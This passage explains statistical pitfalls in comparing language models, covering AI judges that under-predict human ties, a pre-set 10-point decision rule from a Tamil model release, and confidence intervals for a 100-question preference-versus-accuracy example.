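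An evaluation that replaces people with AI judges could report differences in truthfulness that people didn't see. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, most human labels for truthfulness and safety were ties, but the judges predicted too few of them. Only one judge did better than a simple baseline that mostly predicted ties on those two criteria.

Fixing a decision rule in advance makes it harder to read too much into a small lead. Before the final test of a Tamil language model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) required a new version to beat each of two rivals by at least 10 points, with an uncertainty interval entirely above zero. An AI judge supplied the preferences, but the rule would work equally well with human votes. B's 8-point lead in the 100-question example would be too small to meet it.

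A's lead in accuracy isn't certain either. The 95% interval for B's share of the vote runs from about 44% to 64%, and the interval for A's 10-point lead in accuracy runs from about −1 to 21 points. If about 600 questions gave the same proportions, both leads would be large enough to rule out a tie. The evaluator would then have to choose between a model that people like better and one that is right more often.
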